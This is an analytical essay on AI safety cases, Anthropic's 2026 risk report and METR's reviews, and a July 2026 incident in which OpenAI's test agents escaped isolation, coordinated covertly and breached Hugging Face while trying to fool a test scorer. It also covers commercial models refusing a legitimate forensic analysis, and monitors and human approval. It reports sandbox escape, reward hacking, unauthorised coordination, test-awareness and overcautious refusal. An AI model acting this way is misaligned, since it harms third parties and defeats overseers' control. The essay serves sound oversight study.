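Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Offshore oil and gas companies had to write them under 1992 regulations, introduced four years after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Regulators who use safety cases set a goal and leave the company to argue that it has met it, instead of prescribing the details of the design. This approach suits a technology for which nobody yet knows the right detailed rules, which is one reason AI researchers became interested in it.

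Joshua Clymer and colleagues applied the idea to the most capable AI models in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). They described four kinds of argument a developer could make: that the model can't cause a catastrophe, that the developer's controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic the same year. Its researchers drafted an argument that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills, and later an argument that a developer can keep control of a model that might try to cause harm. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their safety policies.

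Anthropic then tried out a full argument. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe by acting on their own. The company published the report with two reviews, one internal and one by METR.

The two 2026 papers criticize this work on different grounds. Lee and colleagues think the older method is no longer adequate for AI. Engineers design an aircraft's control system to a specification, study how it could fail, and can expect the same input to produce the same output. AI developers train a model and then find out what it can do. They may have no correct answers to test it against, so they argue that it is no worse than the people or software it replaces, which may never have been certified themselves. A company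 that builds a product on another company's model may not know when the model changes.

Feakins and colleagues reply, in effect, that AI developers have discarded parts of the older method that would still work. Clymer and colleagues wrote about a "deployment window", a set period when people use a model, and much of the later research also focuses on what developers can show once a model is finished. An aircraft maker cites decisions made throughout an engine's design as well as test results. An AI developer could likewise explain how its choice of training data and methods reduced a particular danger.

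A developer can accept both criticisms, but the second is harder to act on for AI than for engines, because developers can't reliably predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence about a model than about an engine, so the safety case has to rely more on testing.

### A small safety case for an agent

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to maintain its customer records. The agent will carry out 100,000 tasks a year, and the company's top claim is that the agent will cause fewer than 2 serious losses of customer data a year on average. Three smaller claims support this.

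| Claim | Evidence | Expected result in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Listed misbehaviours are rare | In tests, the agent did something on a list of five misbehaviours in 1 task in 10,000 | 10 misbehaviours |
| The monitor catches most of them | It flagged 95% of planted examples | 9.5 caught, 0.5 missed |
| Responders act in time | In drills, they stopped 95% of flagged actions before any data disappeared | 9.03 stopped, 0.47 stopped too late |

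If the company loses some data every time a misbehaviour gets through, it should expect 0.5 + 0.47 losses a year, or about 1. This estimate applies only if the agent works solely on this database and always with the monitor running. The company assumes that real tasks resemble the test tasks, that the planted examples were as hard to spot as real ones, and that alerts won't arrive in bunches too large for the responders to handle.

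Now suppose the agent starts replacing inconsistent-looking details with plausible guesses. It has permission to edit records, and the company asked for tidy records. But some of the original details were right, and the company can't recover them. The agent does this in 1 task in 500, or 200 times a year. The list of misbehaviours includes deleting files and switching off logs, but not replacing details with guesses, because nobody thought of it.

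The company now loses data about 201 times a year instead of once, even though all the evidence in the table remains true. The agent still commits a listed misbehaviour in 1 task in 10,000, the monitor still flags 95% of those, and the responders still stop 95% of what the monitor flags. The error is in inferring "the agent will rarely cause losses" from "listed misbehaviours will rarely cause losses", which is valid only if the list contains every behaviour that matters. A careful author would have stated that assumption, but the list would still have been incomplete.

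The company could get some evidence about whether its list is complete by having reviewers read randomly chosen transcripts, including ones the monitor had passed. If a behaviour happens in 1 task in N, they need to read about 3N transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a behaviour that happens in 1 task in 500, that is 1,500 transcripts, or 25 hours of work at a minute each. For 1 task in 100,000, it is 300,000 transcripts, which is everything the agent produces in three years.

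A small random check can therefore find common surprises with little effort, and most overseers should probably do one. It can't rule out rare surprises, and a rare one may do the most damage. The reviewers also have to recognise harm, which is difficult when a guessed telephone number looks exactly like a real one.

### Doubts and degrees of confidence

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in a safety case. A customer's complaint about a lost record is a defeater for the company's top claim. If the agent can tell when it is being tested and behaves better then, that is a defeater for the evidence that misbehaviour is rare. The possibility that the list of misbehaviours is incomplete is a defeater for the inference from those misbehaviours to all harm. The case's writers should answer each defeater, change the case, or state openly that they accept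 the doubt.

*Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), by John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, proposes measuring confidence in a case by reporting how many defeaters people have identified and how many of those they have eliminated. A score of 17 out of 20 is informative, but it does not mean that the top claim is 85% likely to be true. The three remaining doubts may be the serious ones, and the score leaves out doubts that nobody has raised. People writing a case can always add "our list may be incomplete" as a defeater, but they can't eliminate it, because a fundamental surprise comes from something that nobody was in a position to list as a specific doubt.

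Authors can also attach probabilities to their claims, but these are hard to combine. If a top claim depends on 20 independent smaller claims, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all 20 are true is only about 82%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), by Barrett, Fox and colleagues, works through an argument about misuse of AI for hacking. They found confidence hard to quantify, but trying to quantify it helped improve the case.

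In its August 2026 report, Anthropic mostly expressed likelihoods in words. For example, it judged unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive to be "very unlikely" in its models. It supported this with four smaller claims, which draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, how it trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. It gave each of the four a weaker rating, either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

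Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one if they don't share a flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden problem, and that each of two tests would miss it 20% of the time. If the model passes both tests and they fail independently, the chance of a hidden problem falls to about 0.4%. If the second test misses exactly what the first one misses, the chance falls only to about 2.2%. A model that can tell when it is being tested could create this kind of shared flaw and weaken several kinds of evidence at once. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument and acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

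### Keeping the argument up to date

A dynamic safety case is one that its owners update as new evidence arrives. Lee and colleagues outline three tools for maintaining one. The first assembles the case and changes it after each round of design or testing. The second lets a regulator or independent assessor check that the case is complete and that the controls still work. The third is a registry that stores the approved versions so that reviewers can trace changes. The paper also builds on an earlier proposal to link claims directly to live measurements.

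At the company with the customer records, staff might plant test examples in the monitor's traffic every week. If the monitor's detection rate fell from 95% to 80%, expected losses would rise to 2.4 a year. The software would report that the top claim no longer held, and the company could restrict the agent that week instead of waiting for an annual review to reveal the problem.

But the software would give no warning about the agent's guessing, because every number it tracks would stay the same. It can update a figure in the tree, but a person has to notice a missing branch. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that developers' discoveries during testing keep changing what a case needs to cover, and that this process is rarely recorded in current practice. They illustrate their approach with a government system that uses AI to evaluate tenders. One example can show that people can use the templates,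 but it is weak evidence that the resulting cases would catch a new problem.

Large cases would also take a lot of upkeep. Suppose a case contains 200 pieces of evidence, half of which depend on the version of the model, and checking each of those takes one person a day. Every new version then requires 100 days of work. If versions arrive monthly, the company needs about five people working on this full-time. Software can rerun many of the tests, but somebody still has to decide whether a strange result means the model has changed or the test is faulty. If the owners deal with the workload by approving updates automatically, the case will change every day without anyone reading it.

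Evidence can also become less useful over time. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to measure further improvement. Running a saturated test more often doesn't help. Someone has to invent a harder one, and until then a branch of the safety case has weaker support than it had six months before.

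### How Anthropic's argument fared under review

Anthropic's August report is the most detailed public argument of this kind that an AI company has had outsiders review. The 186-page report covers the period up to 15 July 2026. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low and supported this with eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some kinds of misalignment had gone undetected.

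One of Anthropic's claims is noticeably weaker than the rest. The company thought it only "somewhat likely" that it could prevent catastrophic harm if a model had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that no such misalignment exists, which is the hardest kind of claim to find evidence for.

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

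METR thus accepted the top claim while doubting several of the arguments supporting it. It agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Each more capable model weakens that argument, so the verdict on July's models can't simply carry over to their successors. The doubt about detection is just as serious. If Anthropic's methods would have given the answer "low" whether or not the risk was low, the answer provides little information.

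METR's verdict also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and expected different terms of access in future. The report described Anthropic's models only up to a date more than three months before they published their review.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a less favourable verdict on a different part of Anthropic's reasoning, finding that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from AI automating research and development. METR's more favourable verdict in November drew on far more evidence, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other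 developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

Anthropic may have a good reason for secrecy, but an argument lacks one of the main advantages of a safety case if outsiders can't trace it to its evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's numbered claims are a step in that direction. They are structured enough for METR to criticise, but it is hard to say what observation would disprove a claim that something is "somewhat likely".

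### The Nimrod and the danger of paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had missed an excellent opportunity to find the flaw when they completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before the fire.

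Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. People treated the safety case as a way to document what they already believed. When BAE Systems handed over its work, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave suggested that engineers write "risk cases" instead of safety cases, to keep their attention on what could go wrong. The ministry later considered and rejected that approach, according to Feakins and colleagues.

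Nancy Leveson, one of the founders of resilience engineering, argued more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to explain away evidence that it isn't. This confirmation bias affects honest, competent engineers too. Leveson proposes giving engineers the opposite task of finding out how the system could be unsafe. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has similar worries about how safety cases affect people's thinking, and would rather developers concentrate on gathering evidence.

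The pressure on AI developers is probably stronger than on the Nimrod's engineers, because the people who write the argument usually work for a company that wants to release its model before its competitors do. Anthropic's report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude may well find mistakes in a long document, but it is hardly an independent judge of whether Claude models are safe.

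Feakins and colleagues defend safety cases by arguing that such criticisms describe badly made ones. Safety engineers call a case that merely confirms a decision "paper safety" and have warned against it for years. Work on a good case begins during design and continues until the system goes out of service. Staff keep adding to a log of hazards, and they write down their assumptions so that others can challenge them.

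This is a fair reply, since a method can be worth having even if some people use it badly. But if every failure is counted as misuse, no failure can be evidence against the method. The Nimrod's engineers also recorded hazards, then left most of them unresolved. Early advocates of AI safety cases pointed out that many industries use them, but a long history of use doesn't show that they prevented accidents. Showing that would require comparing companies that used safety cases with similar companies that relied on something else.

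A safety case that covers a system's whole life gives people more chances to notice a danger it left out. During training, for instance, they might discover that an agent gets higher scores when it guesses, long before it handles a customer's record. They would still have to recognise the guessing as a hazard. The example case that Feakins and colleagues drew up for an AI model follows two dangers through development and use: a model that deceives its developers, and one that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. Two dangers are enough for an illustration, but anyone writing a much larger case would also have to start from the dangers they could name.

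### What adaptive capacity cannot replace

Developers can use a safety case to stop harm before it starts. Suppose the company with the customer records had found in its tests that the agent committed a listed misbehaviour in 1 task in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. It would have expected almost 10 losses a year, well over its limit of 2, and could have kept the agent out of use. Even excellent responders can act only once there is something to respond to. That may be soon enough if people can reverse the damage, but it is too late after an irreversible catastrophe. Anthropic's report therefore makes separate claims for reversible and irreversible threats.

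A safety case can also make clear who is responsible. Feakins and colleagues describe a "risk owner", a person or organisation that either accepts the risk remaining after every precaution or pays to reduce it further. In British safety law, the owner must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This test is hard to apply to the worst AI risks. If a disaster would be infinitely bad, so is even a tiny chance of it, and no precaution could be disproportionate. Somebody has to judge how much precaution is enough, and a signed case at least records who made that judgement and on what grounds. People who improvise rarely leave such a record. After the explosion in Taiwan, for example, hospital staff coped well but lost track of some patients' identities.

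However, a safety case can block a release only if the developer has agreed to stop when the argument fails. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a public exchange about this between Nathan Calvin, a campaigner on AI safety, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin objected that the latest version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

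Amodei has a point, because a rule written for foreseen conditions may be a bad guide in unforeseen ones. But this kind of flexibility is different from the adaptive capacity of an emergency department or a control room, where staff use their freedom to deal with a danger. A fixed commitment is most valuable when a company would prefer not to have it, because a company under commercial pressure can use the same freedom to carry on despite a danger.

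Written assumptions can also help the people who respond to a surprise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which the company told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. If a safety case had listed isolation from the internet as an assumption, staff who learned that it was false could have gone straight to every claim that depended on it. But somebody would still have had to check the connection to discover the error, and until then the argument would have looked as sound as before.

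## What happened when AI agents surprised their overseers in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intruder and cut off its access without knowing whose it was. OpenAI found out roughly a week after the intrusion had ended, although some of its staff had noticed related behaviour in late May.

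The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on isolation to contain them. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They were meant to work separately but began to exchange messages and divide up the work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents joined in and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

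### What OpenAI's staff saw and decided

Most of the dates come from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
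| 4–6 July | Agent activity put a shared internal service out of action, and responders found that somebody had taken control of it | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses they had found |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | OpenAI restarted its cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI knew of the intrusion at Hugging Face | Tests continued |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a security incident the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
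| 19 July | A security alert at 12:03 reported unusual account activity | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Evidence from both companies matched | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test |

The responders on 27 June knew that agents were exchanging messages through a channel they should not have had. Eight days later, according to the technical report, this was not apparent to the leaders of incident detection and response. People inside the company had noticed this exchange twice, but those who decided on the July repairs still did not know about it.

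OpenAI gives no reason for the on-call staff's advice. The staff may have taken an alert about hacking as a sign that the test was working, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers.

The July repairs made the system more robust against the faults that responders had found, but those faults were not the whole problem. By 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board. Most staff at the hospital with the 67-hour computer failure had likewise settled on the first fault they found.

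OpenAI made the link to Hugging Face partly by luck. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. The responders then learned, as the blogger Willison notes, that Hugging Face had already cancelled the login details because the attacker had used them. In early coverage, the news site The Decoder reported that a week or more passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery. The gap was about eight weeks if counted from the internal team's observation in late May.

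### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face used AI software to sort its security alerts, and the software revealed the intrusion by combining several signals, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). But it did not alert people quickly enough. The busiest day of the attack was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 of roughly 17,600 recorded actions, and the security team cut off access on Monday. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools had produced signals, but the system did not rank them as urgent enough. Anzenna, a security company, says the software combined signals correctly but did not page anybody. These accounts differ on how well the software combined the signals, but agree that the alarm did not reach a person in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder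 within minutes on any day.

Staff then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first gave the log to leading commercial AI models, which refused to analyse it because it was full of real attack commands and their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and ran it on the company's own computers. Hugging Face estimated that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. That is plausible, since a person reading one event a minute would need about 283 hours to read the log. Running the model there also kept the stolen passwords and the attacker's data inside the company.

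This was a good example of adaptive capacity. It depended on resources the company already had for other purposes, just as Consolidated Edison relied on spare cable in 2001. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so it had suitable computers and people who knew how to run such a model. A small firm with neither might have had no way around the refusals.

Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and check a model of their own before they need it. The training organisation SANS agrees, arguing that a process for requesting exceptions from a model's provider is no substitute for a tested fallback. OpenAI did grant an exception to Wijk and colleagues, lifting similar filters that they ran into while investigating the incident. But they were working in OpenAI's offices at its invitation, and a company under attack can't count on that much help.

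### Which patterns of breakdown fit?

OpenAI's record best fits one of Woods's three patterns of breakdown, getting stuck in an outdated approach. Evidence had been building since May that agents could get past their isolation and help one another do it, but staff treated the signs as separate faults and restarted the tests with isolation still the main safeguard. The technical report acknowledges that agents can behave in new ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The comparison with NASA before the loss of *Columbia* is only partial, because people at NASA discounted evidence they had, while OpenAI's leaders, by the company's account, had not grasped what other staff had seen.

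The evidence that groups at OpenAI were working at cross-purposes is weaker. The people running the tests wanted to measure the agents' full ability, which meant fewer safeguards and very long working times. The people repairing the shared service wanted it secure and running again. These aims could easily conflict, but the published accounts show only that the groups failed to share information. The commercial models' filters are a clearer case of cross-purposes, because they blocked hacking requests as intended but obstructed a company that was defending itself.

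Decompensation, in which trouble grows faster than people can respond, fits only 19 July, because nobody at OpenAI had started responding to the intrusion during the previous 12 days. On the 19th, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the runs. During that time, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Responders caught up fairly quickly, and in the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Shutting down the main model and related models took several more days.

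Outsiders cannot tell whether the responders were overloaded, because the published accounts give no figures for staffing or workload, but the timing of OpenAI's alerts suggests they may have been. The alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, and the last arrived at about five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where the company is based.

### How clear were the early signals?

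Warnings look obvious when they are listed after a disaster, because the list leaves out similar alerts that proved harmless. SANS notes that the early probing in this case showed up as weak signals, each too minor to escalate. OpenAI has not published how many alerts like the one on 27 June its staff see, or how many turn out to be harmless.

Suppose staff see 100 such cases a year, and one of them comes before a serious breach. Staff who always advise carrying on will be right 99 times, but they could still be making a bad choice, because missing a breach does far more harm than pausing a test unnecessarily. If each pause only delays a test by a day, 100 pauses a year may be worth it to prevent one breach. It is therefore fair to criticise the decision on 27 June because staff could have paused the test while they found out more. That criticism doesn't depend on hindsight, whereas expecting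 them to have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face would.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its summary for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, uses "should have" instead, which admits a failing and not just a missed opportunity. In both, OpenAI acknowledges that it is judging with the benefit of hindsight.

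Senator Josh Hawley was harsher, calling it reckless that testing continued after OpenAI had detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). The charge would be fair if OpenAI's leaders understood the danger and carried on anyway. OpenAI says they did not understand it, so the charge depends on who knew what in June and July.

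### Barriers and responses in OpenAI's reforms

Many of OpenAI's reforms strengthen its barriers. The company is restricting internet access from its research systems, running risky code in stronger isolation, and adding a second, independent layer of network controls. It is using its own models to search for weak points. It is also training models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible, instead of looking for a workaround.

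These changes make OpenAI more robust to a repeat of what happened in July. But researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The July repairs support that view, since agents got past them almost immediately.

Other reforms help OpenAI respond to incidents. Monitors must now read the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and testing that involves tool use. (GPT-5.6 Sol is a released model that played a smaller part in the attack, which an unreleased research model led.) Severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end an experiment themselves. OpenAI is building tools to halt every test of a given kind at once, and is specifying which teams must join a response and who can approve a restart. Defining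 these roles may matter most, because the people who decided to restart in July lacked information that colleagues already had.

Under a new rule, OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The test on 27 June continued because nobody had concluded that it had to stop, whereas the new rule makes pausing the default after an alert of that severity.

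If the rule had applied on 19 July, it would have required a pause by 12:33 instead of 17:37. The agents made their main gains inside OpenAI that day after 14:40, so the pause would have come first. This assumes that staff would have put the alert in the most severe class, which is far from certain for a report of unusual account activity.

Although the rule is planned in advance, it can help with a danger that nobody has named, because staff act on their uncertainty without needing a diagnosis. NATS's supervisors did something similar when they limited flights before they knew what had failed. The rule also handles overload fairly well. If four severe alerts arrive together and the team can check only two in half an hour, the activities behind the other two alerts pause.

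Pauses slow research, so researchers will want fewer of them. OpenAI could satisfy them by making its monitors more accurate. It could also narrow the definition of a severe alert, which would bring back the old habit of continuing by default. OpenAI has so far named possible triggers for escalation that include attempts to get round boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security. These closely match what happened in July, and an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour might not qualify.

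### Would the new monitoring have given a day's warning?

OpenAI says its current reasoning monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, if they had been running. The breach began early on 11 July, so the page would have come by early on 10 July, over nine days before the alert that OpenAI acted on.

OpenAI already had reasoning monitors on much of its training and internal coding, but had not applied them to these tests. The monitors would probably have noticed something, because agents wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating, and some recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company's monitoring as inadequate, and this gap in coverage was a large part of the problem.

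The exact claim is harder to accept. While reviewing past records, OpenAI used what it had learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. Good results on the same incident would therefore show that the monitors can catch a repeat, but would be much weaker evidence that they can catch behaviour nobody has studied yet.

OpenAI also gives no rate of false alarms. ExploitGym involved tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless runs, a test with 30,000 agents would produce about 30 false pages, and after several such tests staff might not take the next page seriously. A page also would not have stopped the run by itself. Staff investigated an alert on 27 June, found the agents' message board and let the run continue. The claimed day of warning would help only if the 30-minute rule, or something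 like it, made people act on it.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They agreed with the company to investigate seven questions about the agents, on matters such as their instructions, reasoning and attempts at concealment. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned reforms, as well as the observation in late May and the events of 19 July. Their report therefore can't settle whether OpenAI's staff made reasonable decisions,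 or whether the new monitors would have worked.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. They could not run the model that led the attack, and they depended on OpenAI for data. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they left much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. This was the released model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators sometimes missed for a while, and the investigators could not rule out that the agents had misled them.

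The arrangement also had strengths. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, and they substantially revised their findings as a result. They call the exercise an excellent precedent. They also admit they worried while drafting that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to go further by releasing the details of the attack for others to study and providing $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

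### Regulators and similar incidents

Public authorities can ask questions that the outside investigators could not. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI's safety controls and oversight had broken consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Hawley sent the company 16 questions in September and gave it until 1 October to answer.

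*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by October the EU's AI Office was looking into Anthropic as well as OpenAI, although lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covered such cases. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

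Anthropic's incidents had a different immediate cause, the misconfigured internet connection, but Anthropic too learned of them only afterwards.

OpenAI attributes its own case to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages that drew them away from their goals. That combination may well be rare, but some of its parts are not. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also set up unauthorised message boards, and OpenAI's agents rebuilt theirs within days of losing it.

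## How can human overseers keep the ability to step in?

To act on a surprise, a person has to notice it, understand it, have the authority and time to respond, and have kept up the necessary skills. Lacking any one of these can stop them. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff noticed that agents were exchanging messages and had time to pause the test, but advised that it could continue. An overseer who has each of the five things 90% of the time, independently of the others, has all five only about 59% of the time.

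### Noticing

Many companies try to keep people aware of what an agent is doing by having the software ask for approval. For example, a coding agent stops before it runs a command, and a person approves or rejects it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's own coding agent, calls the drawback "approval fatigue," meaning that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

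Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove they were careless, because most of the commands were probably harmless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands.

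Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most human approvals with its own product. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, so real users may be more careful. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since most testers missed the danger even when they were fresh. A person would also have added little as a second check, since the testers blocked only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through.

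Prompts that ask users to approve an agent's action can leave out what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not how the command would affect the user's files. A short, routine-looking command can run a long script that the user never sees.

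People who oversee some things carefully can be careless about others. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The survey doesn't show why, but heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more approval prompts. The sample wasn't representative, and respondents may have misreported their habits.

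*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a tiring reviewer to argue that asking more questions can make oversight worse. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, 5 of them dangerous. A reviewer who sees all 200 catches 20% of the dangerous ones, or 1. If a filter passes on only the 20 riskiest-looking actions, including 4 of the 5 dangerous ones, the rested reviewer catches 80% of those 4, or about 3. These numbers are invented, and the model hasn't been tested on people. The filter also hides the fifth dangerous action from the reviewer, so a few of the 20 actions reviewed should be chosen at random.

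Experienced users seem to move from approving an agent's actions to watching them. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Interruptions also rise, from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a change of strategy. The interruption rate shows that experienced users still step in, but not whether they do so at the right moments.

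### Understanding

Software that helps people notice trouble can also mislead them. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a test of this by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed 10 past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. They worked under four conditions: without AI, with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and with both the prediction and the annotations.

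AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding the annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even though the annotations pointed to data that could have exposed a wrong prediction.

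A loss can exceed 100% because the researchers measured how well participants told emergencies from other cases. Suppose a nurse without AI gives emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8. A 100% loss closes it, so the ratings no longer separate the two groups. A 120% loss makes the gap minus 0.6, which means the nurse is slightly more worried about the patients who are not in danger.

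Participants did not reliably recognise when the AI was wrong, and they misjudged cases that nurses without AI handled easily. This is a problem for any plan that relies on a person to catch the software's mistakes. However, nearly all the participants were students, they were judging records rather than patients in person, and the largest losses in performance came from the worst predictions. Bad advice can do similar damage when people think it comes from a person. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) cites an experiment in which inaccurate advice made physicians worse at reading chest X-rays, whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

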